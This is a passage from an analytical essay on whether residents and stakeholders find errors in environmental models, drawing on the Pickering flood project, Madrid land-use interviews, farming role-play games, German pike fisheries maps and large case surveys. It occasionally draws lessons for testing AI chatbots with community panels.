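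None of this shows that the model had missed anything. Map C marked where residents wanted cleaner air, which they could reasonably want even on streets that met the target. The council was free to draw a zone larger than the law required, and the environment department had told it that one large zone would be easier to manage than five small ones. Yearley and colleagues add that officials seemed happy to let responsibility for the zone's boundary rest with the "public will". They also note that the residents' map agreed well with two years of the council's own data, which made it easy to accept.

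The researchers who report this success had developed the mapping technique and run York's consultation for the council. They were therefore judging their own method, though that doesn't make their account wrong.

### Flooding in Pickering

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, flooded in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2007. In 2001 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, proposed flood walls. Residents objected that the walls would spoil the town and increase the risk to some properties, and the agency withdrew the plan. In 2003 its consultants compared eight options and concluded that only flood walls would reduce the risk enough, but the government did not provide the £6.7 million needed.

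In 2007 a team of university researchers invited local people to study flooding with them. Eight residents joined the Ryedale Flood Research Group, which met six times between September 2007 and July 2008, with field visits and smaller meetings in between. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes the project from the scientists' side, and *Making Space for People* (2008) is the group's own account.

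Flood consultants normally use a hydrological model to estimate how much water will reach a town, then a hydraulic model to estimate how far it will spread. The usual hydrological models treat everything upstream as a single unit, so they are poorly suited to comparing small dams on different streams. The residents shared this criticism, but it did not originate with them. The team's two modellers, Stuart Lane and Nicholas Odoni, already held this view before the group first met and had begun planning a different model.

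At the second meeting, participants corrected the agency's flood maps from memory. Landström and colleagues do not say how far the participants moved the lines or whether anybody checked the new ones. Such corrections are difficult because each line shows where the water would reach in a flood of a certain size. If the line lies beyond where a resident remembers water reaching, the model may be wrong, or the map may show a bigger flood than the resident has seen. Local people near Madrid also had difficulty separating a model's structure from its scenarios.

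The group then marked places where something might hold the water back, and became interested in "bunds", low earth dams that let a stream through until it reaches a certain flow and store the rest. The modellers' original program couldn't represent bunds, so they dropped it and developed a simpler one, which the group tried out on laptops in January 2008. The residents had changed which question the scientists asked and which model they built, but this is different from finding a fault.

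Upstream storage had also been considered before. The consultants had modelled it in 2003, and the agency's 2007 plan for the wider river basin had recommended looking for places to store floodwater. The group argued that the earlier studies had looked in the wrong place, considering only a large structure on a tributary that contributed little to flooding in Pickering. One resident said another stream was "where all the water comes from". Landström and colleagues describe the earlier work slightly differently, as two reservoirs in the upper catchment. If the residents were right, they had spotted a serious mistake in how the experts tested storage, but neither account gives the measured tributary flows needed to check this.

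Residents' knowledge clearly resolved one problem. In the consultants' old reports, the modellers found evidence that seemed to contradict their estimate of the 2007 flood's peak. When they took this to the group in May 2008, local members explained that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used to estimate the flow. Flow is the cross-sectional area of the water multiplied by its speed, so the estimate depends on the shape of the channel. At 1.5 metres a second, a channel with an area of 8 square metres carries 12 cubic metres a second. If someone enlarges it to 10 square metres, it carries 15, and an estimate that still uses the old shape will be a fifth too low.

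These figures are invented, but they show why one farmer's digging could confuse several hydrologists. The modellers were satisfied with the explanation, but Landström and colleagues do not mention a new survey of the channel. A survey could have confirmed the explanation independently, and might also have revealed the change without the residents' help.

Residents also blamed flooding on plants and silt that the authorities no longer cleared from the rivers. One made a video of the overgrown banks and another took photographs, which the group compared with a standard picture book to estimate how rough each channel was. Hydrologists use Manning's equation for this:

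speed = (1/*n*) × *R*^(2/3) × *S*^(1/2)

Here *n* is the roughness, *S* is the slope and *R* is close to the depth of the water in a wide river. If *n* doubles, the water moves half as fast at the same depth. To carry the same flow, a wide river must then be about 1.5 times as deep, because depth is proportional to *n*^(3/5).

The group modelled a typical stretch of river and found that plants and silt could add quite significantly to local flooding. This supports the residents' argument that official policy underestimated the effect. But this model did not represent Pickering itself, and the consultants' eight options had already included better maintenance.

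In October 2008 the group showed its bund model to about 200 visitors at the town hall, before anyone had validated it in the conventional way. The group's report proposed "a few small bunds", which it thought would be fairly cheap. In April 2009 a partnership of public bodies and local organisations, including the group, began the Slowing the Flow project. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (Nisbet, Thomas and Roe, 2020) describes the result, which looks rather different from the proposal.

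Standard hydraulic models showed that the bunds the group had proposed would not be enough on their own. The river had cut such a deep channel in places that water no longer spilled onto the floodplain, so engineers would also have to restrict the flow in the channel.

The smaller measures also needed careful siting, because slowing a stream in the wrong place can make flooding worse. Odoni and Lane (2010) therefore set out to find the best locations. Suppose two streams meet above a town. Each peaks at 8 cubic metres a second, one at noon and the other at three o'clock, and each carries 4 when the other is at its peak. The town receives at most 12. If dams delay the first stream by three hours without lowering its peak, the town receives 16. The Ryedale group had also raised questions about timing, but its report attributes them to all its members, so readers cannot tell whether a resident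 or a scientist thought of them first.

The partnership eventually built one large bund, which cost about £2.7 million, as well as two timber bunds and 167 leaky log dams. It also put 187 small heather-bale dams in drains and gullies, and planted 44 hectares of woodland. The large bund can hold 120,000 cubic metres of water, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 for the woodland measures in the same catchment and about 500 for the moorland and farm measures. The large bund therefore provides more than 90% of the storage, although these figures don't count how much the other measures slow the water.

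A rough calculation shows why so much storage is needed. Tom Nisbet and colleagues report that about six properties flood when the beck's flow reaches 12 cubic metres a second, and more than 50 when it passes 15. If the flow rose steadily from 12 to 18 over five hours and took five more to fall back, keeping it at 12 would mean storing ½ × 6 × 36,000 = 108,000 cubic metres, more than ten times what the woodland measures hold.

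The first high flow came in November 2012, before the large bund was built. Local people believed the measures already in place had prevented a flood. Tom Nisbet and colleagues report that an analysis of the data was inconclusive, possibly because the flow had several peaks.

The scheme faced a larger test on Boxing Day 2015, after 50 millimetres of rain fell in 36 hours. Some people said it had saved Pickering from the sort of flooding that hit York, while others said Pickering had simply had less rain. *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding* (2016), a government press release, gives the partnership's own estimate. The partnership's hydrologists compared the rainfall with earlier storms to judge whether Pickering would have flooded without the scheme. They concluded that the measures had cut the peak flow by 15 to 20%, with about half of the reduction from the storage area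 and half from the other measures upstream.

Forest Research says on its project page that it has "a relatively high degree of certainty" that the scheme kept water out of a few homes and the town's museum. This is consistent with the thresholds. A 15% cut keeps the beck below 12 only if it would otherwise have peaked below about 14.1 (12 / 0.85). For a 20% cut, the limit is 15. Floods in that range reach only the first few properties. The estimate depends on what the river would have done without the scheme, which nobody could observe. The partnership's chairman said that the measures had not been fully tested and would not prevent flooding after rain like that of 2007.

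Even if the estimate is exactly right, it shows only that the finished scheme reduced a flood, not that the residents had found an error in the earlier models. The scheme combined their suggestions with several years of engineering and a much larger bund than they had in mind.

### How often local people find errors

There is reasonably good evidence that Cumbrian farmers knew hill farms could not hold their lambs, and that Pickering residents knew a farmer had altered the river. Both groups knew something from daily life that the experts had not taken into account. The theory predicts this pattern, including the farmers' failure to detect how caesium behaved in peat. A single confirmed case is enough to show that local people sometimes detect what experts miss.

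Case reports can't show how often residents find errors that experts missed, because researchers don't choose at random which projects to write up. Suppose researchers run projects in 100 towns, and residents find a real error that the experts missed in 20 of them. The researchers write up 16 of those 20 projects, but only eight of the 80 in which residents found nothing. Two-thirds of the 24 published reports then describe successes, although the true success rate is one in five.

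Two thirds of the published cases would still be successes if residents had succeeded in 60 of 100 towns and the researchers had written up 24 of those projects and 12 of the other 40. Nobody can work out the true success rate from the published cases without knowing how many went unpublished. A company that relied on such cases to decide what a community panel could do for its chatbot might expect far too much.

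Case reports are selective even before anyone decides which ones to publish. Pickering suited the researchers partly because conventional flood defences had already proved too expensive there, and Landström and colleagues say that their method relies on controversy to get people involved. A town where the experts had done a good job would be unlikely to host such a group. The residents also selected themselves, by answering notices posted two weeks before the flood of June 2007. People who volunteer after a flood may know more about the river than their neighbours do, or they may only be angrier about the flooding.

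Local people also disagree with one another, so someone who sides with "local knowledge" in a dispute still has to choose which local people to believe. After the 2007 flood, one Ryedale councillor wanted the flood walls built at once, while another saw no logic in spending millions on walls until the council had tried cleaning out the watercourses. Even in the research group, most members supported upstream storage, but some doubts remained.

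Estimating how often local people find real errors in models would require a record of every objection, including the wrong ones, and of the projects in which people found nothing. That record would include the second group that the Pickering researchers ran in Uckfield, Sussex. None of the three cases had a comparison group of outside experts, so it is unclear whether another hydrologist walking the river at Pickering would have noticed the altered channel.

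## Structured tests: stakeholders judging a finished environmental model

The people of Cumbria and Pickering raised their objections as events unfolded, and nobody kept a complete list. Other researchers have taken a finished model to local people and asked them all the same questions. Millington and colleagues' study near Madrid is the closest of these to a pre-deployment review, because most of the people who judged the model had not helped build it.

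### Seven interviews near Madrid

The modellers wanted to know how changes in farming would affect wildfires, since scrub and trees take over abandoned fields. Their model has two kinds of farmer. "Commercial" farmers choose crops or pasture, and buy or sell land, to maximise profit. Scattered plots and long distances raise their costs. "Traditional" farmers work the land for its cultural value, ignore profit, and keep farming past 65 if they have no heir.

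The modellers ran five scenarios up to 2026. In three, the value of farm products halved, stayed the same or doubled. Another combined the halved value with a growing non-farming population, and the last kept the value constant but made sons less willing to inherit.

In November 2006 they interviewed seven people for about an hour each. These were landowners, officials of farming co-operatives, planners and council officials. Three of them had already given interviews while the modellers were building the model. Every interview followed the same order:

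1. The interviewees said how they expected local land use to change by 2026, and sketched it on an outline map.
2. They looked at maps and films of the model's results and said whether these were plausible.
3. The modellers explained the main assumptions and asked whether they were accurate.
4. The interviewees suggested changes to the model.

Interviewees gave their own forecasts before seeing the model's, so they couldn't simply go along with it. They also judged the maps before anyone explained the rules, so a persuasive explanation couldn't make a poor map look better. A welfare agency could likewise ask claimants what a good answer would contain before showing them the chatbot's.

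The sketches were coarse, so the modellers could only roughly compare them with the model's maps. All seven participants described young people leaving farms for jobs in construction and services, but they disagreed about where the land would change. Those with planning experience found the exercise easiest. A test built around maps therefore favours people who use maps at work, and they may not be the ones who know most about farming.

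### What the interviewees found

All seven thought the model's assumptions were adequate, and most of them then criticised it.

The modellers already knew about some of the problems that were raised. Most interviewees wanted the model to represent markets and farm subsidies in more detail, which the modellers had not done because they lacked data. One official expected more than half of the local vineyards to disappear, and thought the removal of subsidies would make the decline worse. The criticism was valid, and hearing it from most of the interviewees helped the modellers decide what to fix first.

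The interviewees did, however, contradict the modellers on the rules about distance. A co-operative official pointed out that no field was more than 7 km from town and said, "That's no distance." A council official thought the effect might even be the reverse, and that vineyards near the town might be abandoned first because their owners could sell the land for building. This objection is particularly useful because it implies a different map. Abandoned fields should appear far from town if transport costs matter most, but close to it if land prices do.

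Everyone also wanted the model to include urban growth. A local winemaker complained of being unable to afford land because sellers were holding out for developers' prices. Millington and colleagues thought suggestions like this reflected the interviewees' own interests and experience, whereas the model was about wildfire. That is fair, but if speculation determines which fields people stop farming, it also determines where scrub can grow and burn. An evaluator who dismisses such comments as personal concerns may miss a valid finding.

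One interviewee "knew" that a large property in the north-east of the municipality would become a private hunting estate, which the model had not projected. The prediction relied on knowing who owned the land and how the owners got on. The prediction is easy to check, but a model made of general rules may never be able to include that sort of knowledge.

The interviews also gave the model some support. Before hearing about its two kinds of farmer, a council official said that only three or four people locally could really live off the land, while the others farmed part-time or as a cultural occupation inherited from their parents. This is better evidence than if the official had only agreed with the distinction after hearing it explained. It would be much weaker if the official was one of the three people interviewed earlier, since the modellers might have got the distinction from those interviews.

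The study shows that local people can make specific criticisms of a model's rules in about an hour. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether another land-use scientist would also have questioned the distance rules. No one outside the project judged which criticisms were right.

### Judging the scenario instead of the model

Several interviewees picked one of the five maps as "right". They always chose a scenario in which farming became less profitable or fewer people wanted to farm, because that was what they expected to happen. They were judging whether the scenario was likely, but the modellers wanted to know whether the rules were sound.

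Suppose a model contains a rule that wrongly makes farmers abandon their most distant fields first. Its maps show a third of the farmland abandoned if prices fall and almost none if they rise. An interviewee who expects prices to fall will call the first map right and the second wrong, even though the same faulty rule produced both. To test the rule, the modellers need to ask what farmers would do if prices did rise.

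The interviewees were so sure that farming would decline that most could not or would not say how the other scenarios would look on a map. Spain then went into a deep recession, which may have altered some of the trends they took for granted. The interviewees had the least to say about the model under conditions nobody expects, which is where a model is most useful.

The same confusion could easily arise in a test of an AI system. A claimant who says "nobody would ever ask that" is judging the test question, while one who says "that answer would get me into trouble" is judging the chatbot. Both comments are useful, but evaluators should ask for them separately. Otherwise they may count an unrealistic question as a chatbot failure, or ignore a harmful answer because the question seemed unlikely.

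Millington and colleagues suggest explaining the model's rules before showing any maps, though they did not try this. Doing so might reduce the confusion, but the explanation would influence interviewees' first reactions to the results. The researchers doubt that a longer presentation would help much, and would prefer people to change the model's settings and run it themselves. This is easier with a chatbot, because anyone can type in a new question and see how it responds.

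### Turning an objection into a test

An interviewee who says that distance doesn't matter may be right or wrong, and the modellers are hardly neutral judges. Millington and colleagues propose that stakeholders suggest changes to the model and scientists test them against data, an approach they call "stakeholder-driven pattern-oriented modelling".

The modellers would remove the distance rules and run the model again. If the results barely change and still match the observed landscape, the rules are unnecessary. If the results change a lot and no longer match, distance probably matters, and the modellers should go back to the interviewees to discuss how. If the model fits better without the rules, the interviewees have found a fault in it.

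This makes the data the reference standard, so neither side judges its own claims. A model with the wrong rules may still fit the data, a problem known as equifinality. The modellers would therefore compare several patterns at once, such as the total area of farmland, the size of the fields and the ages of the farmers, because a wrong model is less likely to match all three.

Millington and colleagues describe this procedure but did not carry it out. Their scenarios ran to 2026, so someone could now score the seven sketches and the model's five maps against a current land-cover map.

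The procedure should be much quicker for an AI system. If claimants say that a chatbot gives bad advice because it never asks whether they care for a relative, its developers can add that question and rerun the same conversations, though someone still has to decide whether the new answers are better.

### Farmers who played the model's agents

Interviewees may not do what they say they would. Role-playing games get a little closer to actual behaviour. Boissau, Hoang and Castella (2004), in *The SAMBA Role Play Game in Northern Vietnam*, describe a game based on their model of hillside farming in Bac Kan province. According to the model, a household's choice between rice and cash crops on the hills in the 1980s depended on how many workers it had for each person it had to feed.

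Ten farmers from one village played the game for a day in 2000. The board had 1,600 wooden cubes, each representing a plot of 1,000 square metres, and players turned a cube over to change how they used the land. Cards gave each player a family and one to three plots of paddy field. Each family member needed 300 kg of rice a year. Hill rice gave a good harvest in its first year and a much poorer one after that. Cash crops were worth more, at 450 kg of rice per plot each year, but produced nothing until the fifth year.

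In the game, Player A had one paddy plot, five workers and five mouths to feed, and so needed 1,500 kg of rice a year. Player J had two paddy plots, three workers and eight mouths to feed, and needed 2,400 kg. After six rounds, each representing a year, A had savings and loans worth 10,050 kg, while J had a net debt of 1,200 kg. Across all ten households, the five with the most workers per mouth finished with at least 6,000 kg each. The other five finished with 2,580 kg or less, and three of them were in debt.

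The cards determined much of this result in advance, so it supports the model less strongly than it seems to. J's family ate 900 kg more than A's every year, or 5,400 kg over the whole game, which is almost half of the final gap of 11,250 kg. J's extra paddy plot made up for some of this, but A also had more than twice as many spare workers. A's family would probably have finished richer even if both players had made similar decisions.

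The model simulated decisions, so a better test would compare the crops each player chose with the crops the model predicts for the same household. Boissau and colleagues report a "real continuity" between the game, the model and their earlier fieldwork, but they don't make this comparison. Some of the choices they describe don't fit the model very well. In the first round, even players with enough paddy to feed their families planted hill rice, and some confused players copied others.

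Several players said that clearing the forest beside the river would cause erosion, but in the game they cleared it first because it was closest to the village. An interview might not have revealed this choice. The players might be more careful at home, since removing wooden game pieces harms nobody.

Most players thought the game was similar to real life, and they suggested changes to its rules. One was to let farmers grow some hill rice between the cash-crop trees. This small change could alter the model's main conclusion, because a poor family that can harvest rice between its young trees has less need to choose between eating now and earning more in five years.

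### What a satisfied audience can miss

Farmers in Senegal who played the irrigation game designed by Barreteau and colleagues were broadly satisfied with how it represented their schemes. Daré and Barreteau (2003), in *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation*, later used the game again in a village where researchers had developed part of the original model. They filmed the players, then asked them about particular rules. The villagers again accepted the game as a whole, but this time rejected several of its parts.

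One of these was the rule for sharing water. In both the original model and the game, each plot receives twice as much water as the next one downstream. If five plots along a channel are open, the first gets 52% of the water and the last gets 3%. The farmers explained that in practice they partly plug some of the pipes with clay to let more water reach plots downstream. Anyone could check this by looking at the pipes, so the rule is one of the clearest structural faults that role-playing has uncovered.

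The villagers also said that farmers failed to repay loans more because of pests and water shortages than by choice. They recognised the game's social ranks but denied that rank still affected who worked for whom in the fields. Players at the 1999 workshop had made a similar objection, which observers attributed to political correctness. The villagers' more precise version suggests that the earlier players may have had a point, although rank remained a sensitive subject.

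Other knowledge emerged only during play. Each group agreed on a rule for sharing water and then broke it whenever someone's rice crop was at risk. When Daré and Barreteau asked why, the farmers said that protecting sown crops took priority in real life too. People may not think to mention a rule like this in an interview because they follow it without stating it.

Two players quarrelled over water so seriously that the game had to stop, and the group called in a man who had recently mediated a real dispute over loans. This was informative about the village, but it means that the result of a session depends on who is playing. In two sessions of KatAware, a game about managing a South African river, the players seemed to co-operate, but *How is water context impacting the results of a role-playing game* calls the results ambiguous because such sessions are hard to repeat under the same conditions.

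A game also tests a simpler model than the one the researchers started with. Playing the full Senegal model would have taken about sixty people, each making similar choices more than a hundred times, so Barreteau and colleagues simplified it and then wrote a second computer model to match the game. Strictly speaking, the players approved only the simpler version.

When a game and a model produce different results, it is hard to know which is wrong. Amakama, Duserre and colleagues compared a model of disaster response with a tabletop game and found significant differences in the outcomes. The model may have been wrong, but the game may have left something out, or the players may have behaved differently from people in a real disaster.

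Agreement can also mislead if researchers have already used the game to adjust the model. *Combination of process-oriented and pattern-oriented models of land-use change* describes later work in Vietnam in which such sessions helped supply the model's rules and calibrate it. In *Combining participatory approaches and an agent-based model for better planning shrimp aquaculture*, Ligtenberg, Joffre and colleagues (2015) used a game with farmers in the Mekong Delta for both calibration and validation. The validation is not independent unless it uses different sessions from the calibration. Likewise, a community panel's approval of a chatbot is not independent if the panel helped improve it.

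### Pooling what anglers know about pike

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, used a more quantitative approach to test whether ordinary users of a fishery, taken together, understand it as well as scientists do. Their participants were 135 anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers in north-western Germany, along with 17 fisheries scientists.

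Each person drew a diagram of what affects the number of pike in a lake or river. They received cards with labels such as "cormorant", "spawning grounds" and "angling pressure", plus some blank ones, and drew arrows between them. Each arrow had a weight between −1 and 1 to show how strongly one thing increased or reduced another. Researchers call the result a fuzzy cognitive map and can run it as a simple model, for example by raising the angling pressure and working out how everything else changes.

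Aminpour and colleagues averaged the maps within each of the three stakeholder groups, then took the median of the three averages for each arrow. If an arrow's average weights in the three groups were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, its weight in the pooled map would be 0.5. They averaged the scientists' maps separately and used the result as the reference standard.

To compare two maps, they calculated the percentage of strong arrows in either map that appeared in both. For example, if the scientists' map had 40 strong arrows and the pooled map had 45, with 35 in common, there would be 50 different arrows and the match would be 35/50, or 70%. The actual match was also about 70%. The three groups' separate maps scored between 53% and 63%, and a map made from random arrows scored about 30%. The pooled map also behaved most like the scientists' map across 10,000 simulated changes to the fishery.

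Combining the groups helped partly because they had different biases. Anglers put more emphasis on angling pressure, and both kinds of manager put more on habitat. But when the researchers averaged everyone together without separating the groups, larger samples eventually did worse. They think this was because people in the same group learn from one another and share mistakes.

These results are impressive, but the participants may have agreed with scientists partly because they had learned what scientists teach. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), a dissertation that reprints the study, reports that German anglers have to take a 30-hour course that covers aquatic ecology, and that 85% of the fisheries managers had also trained in fisheries management. People who have claimed benefits have usually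 had no comparable training in how the benefits system works.

Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues explain in *A long road to shared understanding* that one of them collected the maps in 2010 for a different project, long before the team analysed them to test the wisdom of crowds. The team tried five ways of pooling the maps, and the median came closest to the scientists' map. Earlier research gave them reason to expect this, but the method still needs testing on another fishery.

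The more serious limitation is that the study could not have detected anything that anglers knew and scientists didn't. It measured success by agreement with scientists, so any such knowledge would have lowered the anglers' score. About 30% of the strong arrows did not match, and these could include mistakes by the stakeholders, the scientists, or both. The researchers say that the scientists' map does not necessarily represent the best available science.

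Taking the median can also erase what only one group knows. Suppose only the anglers have noticed that cormorants take many young pike, and they give the arrow from cormorants to pike a weight of −0.8. If the other two groups' maps have no such arrow, the median of −0.8, 0 and 0 is 0, and the observation disappears. The median is useful for removing one group's bias, but not for finding failures that only one group has noticed. *Development and analyses of stakeholder driven conceptual models* describes a project in the US Caribbean that kept the groups separate. More than 230 people from seven groups helped to make 29 maps of the region's fisheries, and each group named important elements that the others had not.

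A later study of bonefish in Florida has a similar problem with its reference standard. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 210 anglers and guides rated the quality of fishing from 1975 to 2015. Random samples of 66 people gave ratings within about 3% of the full group's on average, and samples of 20 came within about 7%. The results are useful for deciding how many people to ask, but a random sample tends to resemble the full group whether or not the group is right. Jones and colleagues note that the full group's ratings match trends in other regional data.

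They also cite an earlier study by Gray and colleagues that used measurements as its standard from the start. The pooled estimates of 33 anglers accurately described the sizes of fish in a fishery with about 170,000 licence holders. A study with this standard can show that anglers are right where scientists are wrong, which the pike study could not do.

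## Reviews across many environmental projects

Researchers who pool many projects can include the disappointing ones as well as the famous ones. They usually do this with a case survey, in which trained readers answer the same questions about published accounts of each project and convert the answers into scores. Researchers have used two large case surveys to examine whether public involvement is associated with better environmental decisions. The results of both were fairly favourable, though neither included a count of the errors that participants found.

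### Beierle's 239 American cases

In 1999, scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked whether the agency's growing use of stakeholder groups was moving it away from good science. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000), which became a journal article in 2002, tested this concern on 239 published cases. The researchers screened more than 1,800 case studies and kept those set in the United States after 1970 that involved a government agency and described both the process and its results in enough detail. Most cases were fairly routine, and more than 80% concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park.

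Readers scored over 100 features of each case, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded any score that was only an informed guess. Pairs of readers practised on the same cases until they agreed about two-thirds of the time. After that, a single reader scored most of the cases.

Beierle judged the outcomes by eight criteria. Four concerned how the decision compared with a likely alternative, such as whether it was more cost-effective. The other four concerned what participants had contributed, such as information, technical analysis or new ideas. Only 172 cases contained enough evidence for an overall score, and 117 of these (68%) scored high.

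One of the eight criteria, whether participants added information that would not otherwise have been available, is close to the question of missed failures. Participants did so in 49 of the 58 cases that readers could score, or 84%. The other 181 accounts didn't show whether participants had added any, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% (49 of 239), if they added nothing in those cases, to 96%, if they added something in all of them. Beierle acknowledges that when an author doesn't mention new information, a reader can't tell whether there was none or the author thought it unimportant.

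New information also covers much more than finding errors. Beierle's example is a citizens' committee on the Buffalo River in New York State, which pushed for better data on water quality. That was valuable, but the committee could ask for more data without knowing of a fault in the existing data. Beierle also assumed, when scoring contributions, that some public input was better than none. In 69 of the 172 cases, the overall score is based only on contributions, so a project could score high without anyone showing that the decision had improved.

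In about 40% of the cases with enough information, most participants had significant technical knowledge, and in another 45% some did. One power company's advisory group included two physicists and a university biologist. Beierle thinks the label "lay public" fits only the remaining 15%. The results therefore provide little evidence of what lived experience adds by itself, and they may not apply to a welfare agency that invites twenty claimants to test a chatbot.

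### Which kinds of participation did better

Processes that asked more of their participants scored higher:

| Type of process | Cases scored | High-quality outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation or mediation | 47 | 81% |
| Advisory committee seeking consensus | 54 | 69% |
| Advisory committee not seeking consensus | 41 | 63% |
| Public meetings and hearings | 30 | 53% |

The difference between processes that sought consensus and those that didn't is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but it may have causes other than consensus. Beierle points out that processes that seek consensus often last longer, have more money and attract more committed people. They also have an advantage on one of the eight criteria, whether some participants gained without anyone losing, because people who expect to lose rarely sign an agreement.

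One of the failures was at the Lipari landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, where the EPA tightly controlled the agenda of its public meetings and residents had little technical help. Residents came away feeling "ignorant and overwhelmed" and contributed little to the decisions. Another was at Fort Ord, a contaminated army base in California, where the advisory committee wasn't meant to recommend anything and its members had little technical training or outside expertise. Both clean-ups remained controversial.

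At Fernald, a nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, an advisory committee worked for two years with its own outside consultants. The Department of Energy credited the committee with a clean-up plan that saved more than $2 billion. Participants who find no problems may not have been given the time or expert help they needed to find them. A company therefore learns very little about its chatbot if it shows a community panel a few answers for an hour and hears no complaints.

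Failures are probably underreported, partly because of who writes the accounts. Participants, agency staff and other insiders wrote at least 66 of the 239 accounts. Beierle grouped these with cases chosen to illustrate a success or a failure, and compared that group with the rest. High-quality outcomes were reported in 73% of the first group and 68% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Beierle adds that many cases came from dissertations, whose authors can learn as much from a failure as from a success. This is somewhat reassuring about how authors describe their projects, but it doesn't cover projects that nobody wrote up.

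### The 305-case database

Beierle's cases all involved participation, so they can't show how it compares with ordinary decision-making. Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and colleagues at Leuphana University in Germany built a database of decisions ranging from those officials made almost alone to those they shared with the public. *Understanding Learning in Water Governance* (Kochskämper, 2021), a dissertation by a member of the team, reprints their main analysis, first published in 2020.

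The team searched for studies published up to 2014 in four languages and found more than 2,000 cases from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 639 had enough detail to code, and the researchers drew a random sample. They originally reported 307 cases but had entered two of them twice, as Jager, Newig and colleagues (2021) explain in *Corrigendum to: Pathways to Implementation*. Correcting this changed the main results by at most 0.04.

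Three people read every case and scored it separately. They discussed their differences but didn't have to agree, and the team averaged their scores, giving more weight to those based on better information. Agreement was fairly high (0.79, where 1 is perfect), which shows that the readers understood the accounts in much the same way, but not that the accounts were true.

A better outcome meant a decision that aimed to do more for the environment. Readers scored each decision against what would have happened anyway, from −4 (the worst possible result) to 4 (the best). If a wetland was going to lose a third of its area, a plan that accepted this loss would score 0, and a plan that protected the whole wetland would score close to 4. The average score was 0.85, a modest improvement on the existing trend.

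The researchers measured three features of participation: how much people communicated, how well the participants represented those outside government, and how much power they had to shape the decision. Power had the strongest link with the environmental score. Cases one standard deviation higher on power tended to score 0.32 standard deviations higher on the environmental measure, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Going by the spread of scores in the database, participants with full control would reach decisions roughly one and a half points better than participants with none. Communication and representation had only small, indirect effects.

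When the team returned to the database in 2023, it controlled for the goals of the agency in charge, because agencies that share power may already be greener. Participants' power was still the most stable predictor of strong environmental provisions. How much the participants favoured environmental protection was another strong predictor. That is a reason for caution, because conservationists with real power will probably write a greener plan even if they know nothing the officials don't.

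### Local knowledge and the quality of decisions

In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) used the same database to test whether learning explains these better decisions. They scored how much each decision drew on the kind of local knowledge that experts don't publish, and whether it contained a solution that nobody had discussed before. Of the measures in the two case surveys, their combined score comes closest to showing what participants' knowledge added. It averaged only 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.74 for the quality of discussion. Participants may have known more than this suggests, since the score would not count knowledge that officials heard and ignored.

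Decisions took up more new knowledge and ideas when organisers used professional facilitators and structured ways of collecting what people knew (0.35), and when participants had more power (0.21). After allowing for these factors, more intensive communication went with less uptake (−0.22). Newig and colleagues suggest that unstructured talk may turn into politics, groupthink or a series of separate opinions. For a chatbot test, this favours a fixed set of tasks and a standard form for reporting problems over an open meeting.

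Newig and colleagues found that a wider mix of interests made no detectable difference. They measured the balance between, for example, supporters of nature and supporters of development, who may know the same things about a river. That could explain why the result seems to contradict the study of German pike fisheries, where combining groups with different biases helped.

Decisions that used more new knowledge had slightly higher environmental scores (0.16). When the researchers controlled for power, trust and other features of the process, the link shrank to 0.09, which is small enough to be due to chance. They had expected learning to help, but concluded that it may matter less directly than most of the literature assumes.

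This isn't good evidence that local knowledge is useless. The analysis controls for changes in trust during the process, so if residents' discoveries improved decisions partly by building trust, it would attribute that part of the improvement to trust. A correct discovery can also lower the environmental score. If residents prove that a factory's emissions are half the model's estimate, and the council drops an unnecessary restriction, the model becomes more accurate but the decision does less for the environment and scores lower. Newig and colleagues accept that learning may sometimes lead people to leave a policy as it is.

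Residents might find three real faults in a flood model, all of which the agency ignores, while residents elsewhere find none but negotiate a new nature reserve. The second project would score higher in this database, although only the first group found any faults.

### Trust and agreement

Rebuilding trust is one of the most common reasons for inviting the public to take part. Beierle and Cayford judged the 239 American cases against five goals, including trust in institutions, conflict resolution and the quality of decisions. In the 305-case database, readers scored changes in trust among participants from −4 to 4. The average change was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 1.40, so participation usually built a little trust but probably damaged it in some cases.

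The analysis that Kochskämper reprints combines trust, shared norms, resolved conflicts and solutions that benefited everyone into one factor, called "convergence", because they tended to occur together. More communication and more power were both linked to more convergence (0.32 and 0.29). Convergence was strongly linked to people accepting the decision (0.51) and less strongly to the environmental score (0.21). Acceptance was modestly linked to implementation of the decision (0.22), and the model explained only 8% of the variation in implementation.

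Acceptance is therefore a poor guide to quality, since bringing people together seems to do more to win their support than to improve what they are supporting. An agency that wants a quiet launch could find these results encouraging for the wrong reason. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A good plan may have created the trust, and participants who enjoyed a friendly project may have rated its results generously. Newig and colleagues thought this "halo effect" was unlikely to distort their results much, because most of the original case studies drew on an assessment of the agreements as well as participants' opinions.

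### Reviews of group model-building

Most of the cases in these surveys ended in a plan or a permit, but group model-building produces a model. A facilitator helps participants draw the causes and feedback loops behind a problem, and sometimes build a working simulation. Reviewers of this work could therefore check whether participation made the models more accurate. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (2002), in *Group model building effectiveness*, found 107 cases with details of the process and its results, most of them single case studies. Researchers have generally reported good results, such as a better understanding of the problem.

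Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments and comparisons of participants before and after a workshop. They recommend studying several cases at a time, moving from controlled to applied settings, and adding more objective measures to the usual surveys. One of the controlled experiments, *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not. The comparison group is a strength, but the study measured participants' opinions of the process, which can be favorable even when the model is wrong.

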